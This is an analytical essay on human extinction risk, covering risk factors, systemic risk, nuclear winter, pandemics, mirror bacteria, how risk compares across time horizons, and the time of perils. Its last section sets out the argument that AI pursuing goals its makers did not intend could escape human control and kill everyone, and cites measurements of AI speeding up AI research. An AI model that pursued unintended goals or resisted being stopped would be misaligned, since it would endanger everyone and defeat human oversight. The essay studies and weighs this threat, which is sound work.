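Suppose that mistrust between governments makes each of these failures 50 percent more likely, because laboratories hide accidents and countries delay warnings and don't share vaccines.

0.3 × 0.15 × 0.075 ≈ 0.0034, or about 1 in 300

The mistrust has more than tripled the risk without adding a new hazard. It is a risk factor as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term, meaning an event or condition that weakens the defences, often against many hazards at once.

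The multiplication doesn't assume that the layers are independent, because g and e are the chances of failure once the previous layer has failed. The probabilities are hard to estimate. There is some evidence about how often outbreaks start and spread, but there has never been a global catastrophe on this scale from which to estimate e.

In the same formula, halving any one of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction, so it makes sense to spend money first on whichever is cheapest to halve. A large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause worldwide damage, so spending on the second layer, preventing worldwide spread, would achieve little. Deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies for survivors would be better.

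The last layer also separates extinction from other disasters. To kill everyone directly, a hazard must reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated communities. It could be everywhere at once, like a toxin spread throughout the atmosphere, or people could carry it, as they carry a virus, or someone could deliberately hunt down the survivors. Extinction could also come indirectly, if the environment could no longer support people or they lost an ability they needed to survive later dangers.

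One disaster can weaken the defences against another. A terrorist attack at one airport forced flights to divert to another, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway. This removed a safeguard against collisions, and two planes crashed into each other on the runway in the deadliest accident in aviation history.

### Systemic risk and polycrisis

Other researchers start with the worldwide network of trade, transport, finance and politics rather than with particular hazards. Systemic risk is the danger that trouble in one part of such a network will spread until much of it fails. The network also creates many hazards, including nuclear arsenals and greenhouse gas emissions, which, unlike asteroids, result from how people compete and trade.

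A small event can do a lot of damage if it hits a critical point. In March 2021 a single container ship, the Ever Given, blocked the Suez Canal and disrupted billions of dollars' worth of trade. People's reactions can make matters worse. When food prices jump, governments often restrict exports to protect their own citizens, which pushes prices up further for everyone else.

Connections between countries also protect people, since a country with a failed harvest can import grain. Alexander Siegenfeld and Yaneer Bar-Yam compare this to tying together 100 ladders that are leaning against a wall. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all fall. Close connections therefore make small disruptions less harmful and very large ones more harmful.

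Extinction risk also rises as the world depends on fewer kinds of crops and fewer suppliers, because a single failure then affects more people. The world also relies increasingly on technology that no individual fully understands, while older skills disappear. This creates latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until something else happens. For example, farmers who can't grow food without machinery and factory-made fertiliser are in no extra danger until both become unavailable.

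In 2024 Michael Lawrence and colleagues proposed a model of how such problems combine. Slow *stresses* weaken a system until a sudden *trigger* pushes it out of its normal state and into a *crisis*, which can then act as a stress or trigger elsewhere. They call it a *polycrisis* when crises in several global systems become entangled and leave humanity worse off than they would have separately.

Sri Lanka in 2022 fits the model on a national scale. Heavy debts, lost tourism and a ban on chemical fertiliser had weakened the economy. Fuel and food prices then jumped after Russia invaded Ukraine. The country ran out of foreign currency and defaulted on its debts, and protesters drove the president from office.

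Stresses and triggers closely resemble the presses and pulses that Arens and West used to explain mass extinctions, but only in their pattern. Societies can renegotiate debts or import grain, which animals cannot do, and the collapse of a government is far less severe than the death of its population.

In the interview by Wiblin and colleagues, Ord argues that two unlikely and unrelated catastrophes will hardly ever coincide, and that even if one makes the other more likely, the size of the effect depends on which hazard gets worse.

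Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance of a crisis so severe that it makes extinction from a natural pandemic ten times as likely. Ord puts that risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so the added risk is

1/20 × 9 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1 in 22,000

If ordinary political strain raised the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth, it would add 1 in 300 to Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. That is more than 70 times the increase in the previous example. If his estimates are roughly right, moderate strain that worsens a large hazard matters far more than a dramatic chain of events that leads to a small one.

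### Rivalry between states and firms

Rivalry between great powers could raise extinction risk even if they never fought. Powers that remained hostile might still build dangerous weapons and refuse to cooperate against other threats. A calculation that counts only the effects of fighting would leave out these effects of rivalry.

The Cold War provides the best evidence that tension between great powers raises extinction risk. The United States built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War, but the two superpowers built most of the world's arsenal later, when they feared each other and were not directly at war. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. As tension eased in the late 1980s, the number of nuclear warheads began to fall, from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 today.

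The Cold War is only one rivalry, and other things changed in the same years, including the Soviet economy. Fear of war also sometimes led to safer behaviour. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so their leaders could communicate faster in an emergency. Rivals may also invest in vaccines, shelters and other defences, and a divided world is less likely to make the same policy mistake everywhere. Rivalry probably still raises the overall risk, because an attacker needs only one weapon that gets past the defences, but nobody has measured the net effect.

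A company that delays a product for extra safety tests may lose the market to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer a rule that made everyone wait. For most products, the damage from an accident is limited, and regulators can learn from it. Competition becomes an extinction risk only if the product could cause a disaster that nobody survives. People now raise this concern most often about AI.

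### Short-term incentives and weak institutions

A firm or government may also take excessive risks even without a rival, because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could earn $10 billion from a technology with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a global catastrophe that would do $1,000 trillion of damage. The most the company can lose is the $50 billion it is worth.

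Expected cost to the world: $1,000 trillion / 10,000 = $100 billion

Expected cost to the company: $50 billion / 10,000 = $5 million

These invented numbers illustrate why a profitable project can be a very bad deal for everyone else. Fines and lawsuits can't fully correct this, because a company can't pay more than it owns and nobody can sue after an extinction, so effective rules have to apply before the accident.

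Those rules are often weak. Wiblin and colleagues note that in 2020 the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke, had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. Politicians who face an election in four years gain little from preventing a disaster that may be decades away, and each country can hope that others will pay. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the result a "commons risk", in which many people knowingly contribute to a danger because no one can stop it alone.

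Treaties can also encourage the development of the weapons they prohibit. An earlier treaty against biological weapons inspired Japan's biological weapons programme in the Second World War. The programme's planners reasoned that weapons Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially effective.

Institutions sometimes manage global threats well. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This was easier than cutting carbon emissions, because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon became available. Governments have also paid astronomers to find most of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, even though an impact is very unlikely in any politician's lifetime. These cases suggest that modern institutions have specific weaknesses rather than a general inability to manage such threats.

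### Technology and the vulnerable world hypothesis

New technology can create hazards that did not exist before. *Extinction of the human species* argues that further breakthroughs will probably make possible weapons even more devastating than those of the last century, and could also cause accidents or speed up environmental damage.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, because it is very hard to uninvent something.

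The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, nuclear bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. The physicists who first studied nuclear reactions didn't choose this safeguard and could not have known about it in advance.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably resolve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few people would use almost any weapon.

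The number of people with access is crucial. If N people could each cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance q of doing so in a given year, then the annual risk is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each person with access to a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to cause extinction, the total risk is about 0.1% when a thousand people have access and about 63% when a million do. The risk rises because the technology is easier to obtain, even though nobody has become more malicious.

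A technology could be catastrophic even if it doesn't let many people cause mass destruction. A new weapon might give powerful states a strong reason to strike first. A profitable technology might do only a little damage each time someone uses it, but the damage could add up across millions of users. An experiment might also cause a catastrophe that nobody foresaw.

Bostrom sets the bar for devastation well below extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. So even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't follow that technology will kill everyone. He doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball, either. The fact that no one has drawn one yet is only mildly reassuring. If the calculation that limited natural extinction risk is applied to the 81 years since 1945, it gives

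ln(10) / 81 ≈ 0.028

This rules out an annual extinction risk much above 3%, by the same 10% standard, and leaves room for one that would be intolerable.

As remedies, Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone and a much stronger form of world government. Either might stop a lone attacker, but either could also make it easier to establish a permanent tyranny, which would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition.

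### Whether growth can pay for safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that faster growth would often make humanity safer in the long run, which counts against slowing technology down in response to the risk of dangerous inventions. They model a society that can give up some of its consumption to reduce the risk of catastrophe. As people get richer, a little extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, because they have a better future to lose, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety.

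A simplified version shows how this works. Let c be consumption, h the annual hazard rate and V the value of surviving. Let b be the percentage fall in the hazard rate when society gives up 1% of its consumption, and let γ measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A sensible society keeps buying safety until giving up another 1% would cost as much as it gained:

c¹⁻ᵞ = b × h × V

h = c¹⁻ᵞ / (bV)

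If γ is 2 and b and V stay the same, doubling consumption halves the hazard rate. Suppose the rate starts at 0.1% a year and consumption grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate then falls by about 2% a year, and all the future risk adds up to

0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05

That gives about a 5% chance that the catastrophe ever happens. With 4% growth, the chance is about 2.5%. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% forever, the catastrophe would almost certainly happen eventually.

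A poor society would at first spend little or nothing on safety, so its risk would rise with technology and then fall. Aschenbrenner and Trammell call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. This result requires γ to be above 1. In this simplified version, if γ is below 1, a richer society accepts more risk unless V rises fast enough to offset the effect.

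Another argument for faster technological progress is that if each level of technology carries a certain risk per year, moving through the dangerous levels twice as fast halves the time people spend in danger. This works only for risks that recur every year. Bostrom's urn mostly describes transition risks, which come from each new technology, and developing the same technologies faster doesn't remove the dangerous ones. Faster development could even increase these risks if it leaves less time to prepare.

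The basic growth model also assumes a planner who chooses the best level of safety for everyone, while Bostrom worries about a world without one. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that faster growth could increase the risk if policy is bad enough or rapid change is dangerous enough in itself. Rich countries spend more than poor ones on clean air and safe roads, but this spending mainly protects their own citizens. The small size of one treaty office, which has four employees, suggests that they may not spend enough on dangers shared by the whole world.

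### Whether such broad drivers explain anything

Ord's formula is useful only when its minimum level is something people could achieve, such as a world in which fewer laboratories make pathogens more infectious. If the minimum for technology is instead that of the Stone Age, only natural risk remains, which is at most about 0.1% a century by the survival-time limit. Ord's total is 1 in 6, or about 17%, so technology would account for nearly all existential risk. That may be true, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do, because nobody can return the world to the Stone Age, and trying would kill billions.

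Critics can also make the broader objection that a driver such as "rivalry" or "bad institutions" can't predict anything because it can be used to explain any outcome. If a crisis leads to war, rivalry can be named as the cause, and if it leads to a treaty, the explanation can be that rivals had a reason to cooperate. Ord himself warns that the idea of a risk factor can become too broad. Almost any good cause, from schools to world peace, might lower existential risk a little, and people could use this to justify work they already wanted to do while neglecting more specific dangers.

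The complaint is fair when a claim includes only the driver. It has much less force when the claim also includes a hazard and the defence that gets weaker, and could turn out to be false. "Rivalry is dangerous" is too vague to test. But a historian could check the claim that two nuclear powers share fewer warnings about missile tests when their relations worsen, and finding that they shared just as many would count against it.

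A successful test might show that rivalry leads to fewer warnings, and perhaps that fewer warnings lead to more false alarms, but the final step from global catastrophe to human extinction would still rest on judgement. Structural drivers are therefore easier to defend as causes of war and collapse than as causes of extinction, and any percentage attached to their effect on extinction is mostly a guess.

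## How slow drivers compare with nuclear war and pandemics

It is also hard to establish that a global catastrophe caused by a sudden hazard would lead to human extinction. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, so the chance of such an event was about 2% a year. For events that killed 10%, the rate drops to 0.2% a year, or about one event over the whole period. If the rate fell tenfold again for an event that killed everyone, it would be 1 in 5,000 a year, and humans would have had practically no chance of lasting 200,000 years. Killing everyone must therefore have been much harder than this extrapolation implies, at least before nuclear weapons and genetic engineering.

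### Nuclear winter

Most of the deaths from a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Bombs dropped on cities start fires that produce soot. Rain soon washes out soot that stays low in the atmosphere, but soot that rises above the weather can block sunlight for years. Enough of this high soot would cause a nuclear winter.

In 2022 a team led by climate scientists at Rutgers University linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. The largest war they modelled, between Russia and the United States and its allies, used 4,400 warheads and produced 150 million tonnes of soot. In this scenario, the blasts killed 360 million people. Farmland cooled by almost 15°C on average, and three to four years after the war crops yielded about 90% fewer calories. By the end of the second year, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people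 in the countries studied had no food. For wars between India and Pakistan, the number without food ranged from 255 million to 2.5 billion, depending on the weapons used.

These figures assume that international food trade stops, that people eat all their stored food in the first year, and that half the grain now fed to livestock goes to people. The team left out some things that could save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and edible seaweed. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could cause more deaths.

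Even in the largest simulated war, about 1.4 billion people still had food at the end of the second year. That number could fall further because harvests had not yet reached their lowest point. But Australia's wheat crop held up well, and New Zealand also fared better than most countries. Humanity would die out only if something killed the people there as well.

The main scientific dispute is about how high the soot would rise. Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated a war in which India and Pakistan each use fifty small bombs. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), they calculated that the fires would produce about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million that earlier researchers had assumed. Most of it stayed below 12 km, where rain could remove it, and there was no nuclear winter. When the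 team instead placed 5 million tonnes at 9–13 km, they got much the same cooling as the earlier studies, so the two sides roughly agree about how high-altitude soot affects the climate.

Critics objected that the district Reisner's team simulated contained too little fuel for a firestorm. The simulated war also involved only a hundred small bombs, so the result is weak evidence about a war with thousands of larger ones and doesn't refute the estimate of five billion deaths. Reisner himself told the science magazine Eos that the effect of nuclear war on the climate is still unresolved.

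The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the research without backing either side. It finds large uncertainties at every step from the detonations to the famine, including how much of a modern city would burn. It suggests 2,000 warheads as a plausible number for a large war, fewer than half the number in the Rutgers scenario, though the real number would depend on the combatants' decisions. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that university scientists mostly predict severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories mostly doubt it. He suspects that institutional interests have shaped the debate. His suspicion is a reason to want independent checks, such as the United Nations panel expected to report in 2027, but it can't show which side is right about the soot.

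Ord knows of no scientific pathway by which a war with today's arsenals would lead to human extinction. He expects the arsenals to grow, however, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads could not be extended beyond February 2026. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) say in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in extinction. Some people survive the famine in the Rutgers model, which is a good reason to think that famine alone would not cause extinction. Kaiho forecasts a 28–51% loss of species after a major war, which is well short of a mass extinction.

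### Natural and engineered pandemics

A pandemic leaves fields and power stations intact, but it spreads wherever people travel. The 1918 influenza killed 1–5% of the world's population. The diseases that Europeans took to the Americas were far deadlier, killing 90% of the indigenous population by one estimate. Conquest and forced labour added to the toll, but many indigenous peoples survived.

Natural pandemics tend to leave survivors for several reasons. A pathogen that kills quickly has less time to spread, and natural selection favours pathogens that spread well, whether or not they kill. Some people are resistant, others avoid contact, and a few live in places the disease never reaches. Disease contributed to fewer than 4% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008.

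Someone who designs a pathogen could try to get around these limits by combining high lethality with easy transmission, or by releasing several pathogens in many cities at once. In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues described two ways such an attack could bring down civilisation. In a "wildfire" pandemic, the disease spreads so fast and kills so many that essential workers stay at home, and food, water and power supplies fail. In a "stealth" pandemic, the pathogen causes no symptoms at first and infects most of humanity before anyone notices.

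A stealth pandemic is the more worrying route to extinction because it could evade defences that depend on detecting an outbreak. The pathogen would still have to reach isolated communities and kill or sterilise nearly everyone it infected.

Expert judgements of pandemic risk differ widely. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie called the chance that an engineered pathogen would be the main cause of human extinction extremely low, while Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is 1 in 30 over the next century. Part of the gap exists because Ord's figure covers every kind of existential catastrophe they could cause, not just extinction. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more common, but little evidence for assessing the risk of a laboratory accident or a deliberate attack.

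Covid-19 gave mixed evidence about humanity's ability to respond to pandemics. Several vaccines were ready within a year, when most experts had expected at least two. But Ord observes that the early spirit of cooperation lasted only a few months, and that governments afterwards spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He is more hopeful about laboratories' new ability to sequence all the genetic material in waste water, which could reveal a stealth pathogen before anyone falls ill, and about better ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, which could slow the spread of almost any airborne disease.

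### Mirror bacteria

Nearly all pathogens infect a limited range of hosts, but mirror bacteria might not have this limit. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Evolution can't produce one, because it can't reverse everything at once, but a laboratory might eventually build one.

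Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, set out how such a bacterium could cause a disaster.

1. It escapes from a laboratory, or someone releases it. Researchers could make it dependent on a nutrient that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat the safeguard.
2. It finds food. Some nutrients have no left or right form, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on these alone.
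3. It avoids its enemies. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it.
4. It enters animals and plants. Bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally kills them. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond to mirror bacteria weakly or not at all.
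5. It multiplies inside its hosts and spreads from them into soil and water, from which it can infect others again and again.

Adamala and colleagues can't rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". Antibiotics could protect some people, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean. The warning is striking because several of them had hoped to create such bacteria, and most were sceptical of the danger at first.

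The evidence covers only parts of this sequence. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist the processing that normally alerts the immune system and often fail to trigger antibodies, but nobody has observed a mirror organism. British scientific advisers note that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacteria to infect normal cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Step 4 doesn't require the bacteria to enter cells, though, since they could multiply in the surrounding fluids and tissues.

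Infecting a species also doesn't necessarily wipe it out. McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes the technical report behind the warning as saying that mirror bacteria could drive "vulnerable" plants and animals to extinction. Those could be far fewer than 75% of species. Still, mirror bacteria are the clearest example of a modern hazard that might cause both human extinction and a mass extinction.

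In 2024 Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least a decade away, though The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that advances in biology and AI are bringing it closer. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, argue that governments can't wait and adapt as they go. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, their reasons are that there would be few reliable warning signs and that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

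### Speed, warning, reach and recovery

The sudden hazards differ from the slow drivers in the evidence available as well as in speed. Engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria have never occurred, so the entries for them below rest on judgement.

| Cause | Speed | Warning time | Reach | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Hours or days of fighting, then up to a decade or so of cooling | Minutes to months | Billions of people and many species | Good for humanity if enough people survive the famine |
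| Natural pandemic | Months to years | Weeks to months | Mostly humans | Very good |
| Engineered pandemic | Months to years | Possibly none | Mostly humans | Depends on how many people escape infection |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown | Years before the first one exists, perhaps none afterwards | Humans, animals and plants | Poor, because the bacteria would remain |
| Global warming | Decades to centuries | Decades | Many species, and humans mostly indirectly | Thousands of years for the climate |
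| Habitat loss | Decades to centuries | Decades | Many species | Millions of years for lost diversity |

The faster a change happens, the less people and other species can adapt to it. Farmers have decades to adjust to 3°C of warming, but after a nuclear war they might have a single season to adjust to a much larger cooling. However, a long warning helps only if someone acts on it, and people have known about global warming for decades.

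Sudden hazards look more dangerous to humans than slow ones such as habitat loss and warming, which look like the greater danger to other species. Most sudden hazards would still fall short of human extinction because many people would survive. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about eight million people, probably more than were alive when farming began. They would have lost most of their industry but would still have crops, tools and books. There is very little evidence about whether they would rebuild. They would be less likely to survive if the original hazard persisted, as mirror bacteria would, or if a second disaster struck while they were weak.

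### Risks that recur and risks that come once

Comparing a sudden hazard with a slow one also requires choosing a period of time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes "state risks" from "step risks". A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so the total risk grows the longer that condition lasts. People face the risk of an asteroid impact every year they live on Earth, and the risk of nuclear war every year that hostile countries keep nuclear weapons. A step risk comes from a transition, and Bostrom's main example is the creation of machines far more intelligent than people.

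Moving faster reduces state risks but not necessarily step risks. Bostrom remarks that running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

Some hazards involve both a one-time step and a recurring risk. Creating the first mirror bacterium would be the step, but once laboratories knew how to do it, there would be a risk of release every year.

If a recurring risk has the same probability *p* each year, the chance that it strikes at least once in *n* years is

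1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the annual risk of human extinction from natural causes below about 1 in 870,000, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. At exactly that rate, the risk over a century would be

1 − (1 − 1/870,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000115, or about 1 in 8,700

and over a million years it would be

1 − (1 − 1/870,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.68, or about 68%

To find how many years of natural risk would equal a single 10% risk, set the formula equal to 0.1 and solve for *n*:

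n = ln(0.9) / ln(1 − 1/870,000) ≈ 92,000 years

A transition with a 10% chance of killing everyone would therefore be as dangerous as about 92,000 years of natural extinction risk, or about 9,200 years using the more cautious limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. Both limits are upper bounds on the natural risk, so the true equivalent could be much longer.

Willis and colleagues found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. The same formula converts an 80% chance over 100 years to about 1.6% a year. If one such war in a thousand ended in human extinction, the annual extinction risk would be about 1 in 62,000, above even the more cautious natural limit. At the low end of the estimates, the extinction risk from nuclear war would also be negligible.

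### How the horizon changes the ranking

Which cause ranks highest depends on how far ahead one looks. The table compares four risks of human extinction, each considered on its own. The first uses the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for extinction from natural causes, and the other three use invented numbers.

| Cause | 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, 1 in 870,000 a year | 0.01% | 1.1% | 68% |
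| A weapon with a recurring risk of 1 in 10,000 a year | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| A transition this century with a one-time risk of 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| A slow process with a 20% chance of killing everyone about 5,000 years from now | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Over a century, the transition is the largest risk and the slow process is negligible. Over 10,000 years, the weapon is the largest risk and the slow process is the second largest. Over a million years, even natural hazards are a larger risk than the transition, although the annual natural risk has not changed.

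The longest horizon is the least realistic, because it requires assuming that people keep the same weapon for a million years and never learn to deflect an asteroid. A short horizon leaves out damage that people cause now but that arrives later. Anyone who ranks extinction risks should therefore say which period they mean and whether they expect the annual risk to stay the same.

### Whether near-term risks come first

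One argument for starting with nuclear war and pandemics is that humanity must survive the near term to face long-term risks. If humanity dies out in 2060, the climate in 3000 will not affect any humans.

This is true, but it supports a smaller conclusion than it seems to. Suppose there is a 10% risk of extinction this century and a 30% risk in a later one. The total is

1 − (0.9 × 0.7) = 37%

Removing the earlier risk lowers the total by 7 percentage points, to 30%, while removing the later risk lowers it by 27 points, to 10%. The earlier risk makes the later one only 10% less important, because there is a 10% chance that nobody will be around to face it.

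A better reason to put near-term risks first is that only people alive now can act on them. Future generations will know more about later dangers and may have better tools. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that, other things being equal, risks deserve priority if they are soon, sudden and sharp, where "sharp" means that smaller disasters are unlikely to come first as a warning. An engineered pandemic could meet all three conditions, while warming meets none, since it is gradual and its early effects are already visible.

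Slow drivers can become hard or impossible to reverse long before they do their worst damage. Much of the carbon dioxide people emit stays in the air for centuries or longer. Ocean clouds that broke up might not return even if carbon dioxide fell back to today's level, and extinction is permanent. People in 2300 may be much better at solving problems but still be unable to undo these changes.

The useful deadline is the last date at which action would work, which can be much earlier than the disaster. For mirror bacteria, it is before anyone creates the first one. For the loss of a forest full of species found nowhere else, it may be this decade. Lock-in is a strong reason to act early against mass extinction, but a weaker reason to act early against human extinction, because it is doubtful that the changes being locked in could kill everyone.

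### The time of perils

Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe that the present is unusually dangerous but that the danger will pass. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period a "time of perils", when a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity survives it, a very long and safe future may follow.

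The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that the case for giving existential risk overwhelming priority depends on the belief that the risk is high now but will later fall. If it stays high, humanity will probably die out soon anyway, so there is less future to protect by reducing the risk today.

His basic model shows why. Suppose every century carries the same extinction risk *r*, and every century that humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries is then

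(1 − r) / r

Removing all of this century's risk would add just one century to humanity's expected survival, whether the risk is 20% or 1% per century. At 20%, expected survival would rise from four centuries to five, and at 1%, from 99 to 100.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Humanity can then expect to survive 800 centuries, and removing this century's risk raises that to 1,000, a gain of 200 centuries. But if the 20% risk lasts for 20 centuries before it falls, the gain shrinks to about four centuries. The time of perils has to be short, and the risk afterwards very low, for action now to be so valuable.

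Thorstad doubts there is good reason to expect such a drop. Settling other planets, for instance, would protect people from an asteroid that hit the Earth, but might not protect them from a war or a technology that spread with them. Aschenbrenner and Trammell suggest that economic growth could help by leading richer societies to spend more on safety, but that depends on governments actually doing so.

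The disagreement depends on whether most of today's risk comes from transitions or from ongoing conditions, such as hostile states having deadly weapons, a distinction Bostrom draws. Risk from transitions should fall once they are over, provided no equally dangerous ones follow, while risk from ongoing conditions will continue for as long as those conditions do. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics mostly belong to the second group, so surviving a century of these risks would not by itself make the next century safer.

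Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic is still important. More than eight billion people are alive now, and saving them is worth a great deal even if humanity has only a few centuries left. Thorstad disputes the claim that the distant future makes this work astronomically more valuable.

His model also gives a reason to take persistent drivers seriously. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, halving it for this century alone adds half a century to humanity's expected survival. Halving it in every century adds five centuries, raising the expected total from four to nine. A lasting change, such as permanently smaller arsenals or a reliable ban on the most dangerous pathogens, would therefore add ten times as much expected survival as the same reduction for one century. Such changes are hard to sustain because a later government can rebuild an arsenal or abandon a ban.

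## AI as a direct cause of extinction

People decide when to use nuclear weapons and whether to make dangerous pathogens. The most extreme fear about AI is that it would make such decisions itself, against everyone's wishes. Bostrom set out the argument for this fear at length in *Superintelligence*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell developed it in *Human Compatible* (2019). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present the most pessimistic version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The argument has four premises.

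1. People will build AI that is more capable than they are at strategy and science.
2. Some of it will pursue goals its makers did not intend.
3. People will fail to stop it.
4. Everyone will then die, instead of only losing power.

If each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, the chance that all four hold is the product of the four probabilities. Someone who gives every premise an 80% chance gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%, while someone who gives every premise a 30% chance gets 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. People who differ moderately on each premise can therefore differ greatly on the conclusion.

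AI could also help people kill one another. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) mentions that researchers easily repurposed a drug-design system to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In such cases AI makes an existing hazard worse, but a person still chooses to kill.

### More capable than people

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He sees no reason to think the human brain, which has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy, is close to the limit of what is possible. The route to superintelligence that now gets the most attention is AI that does AI research and so helps build its successors.

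METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, mostly on software tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Over a year, that pace would multiply the horizon by

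2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

and bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with the research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

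Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like these favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support him. In October 2026 the company's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests that the task length at which they succeed half the time on the company's own work is a few hours at most, far short of 27 hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

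The same figures show rapid progress, since the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was only 23% in March. Rodriguez adds that AI recently helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years. Naam gives a good reason to distrust forecasts that treat test scores as a measure of real work, but less reason to think that AI will stay behind people at science. Nobody has comparable measurements of strategic skill, and skill at writing software is weak evidence of the ability to outwit governments.

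Even full automation of AI research would not guarantee a superintelligence soon afterwards. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, the labour speeds up research, and the research produces better AI. In a simplified version, suppose that each trip round the loop brings half as much improvement as the one before. The total gain is then

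1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

times the first improvement, and progress fizzles out. If each trip brings more improvement than the last, progress accelerates until something runs short. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be what slows it.

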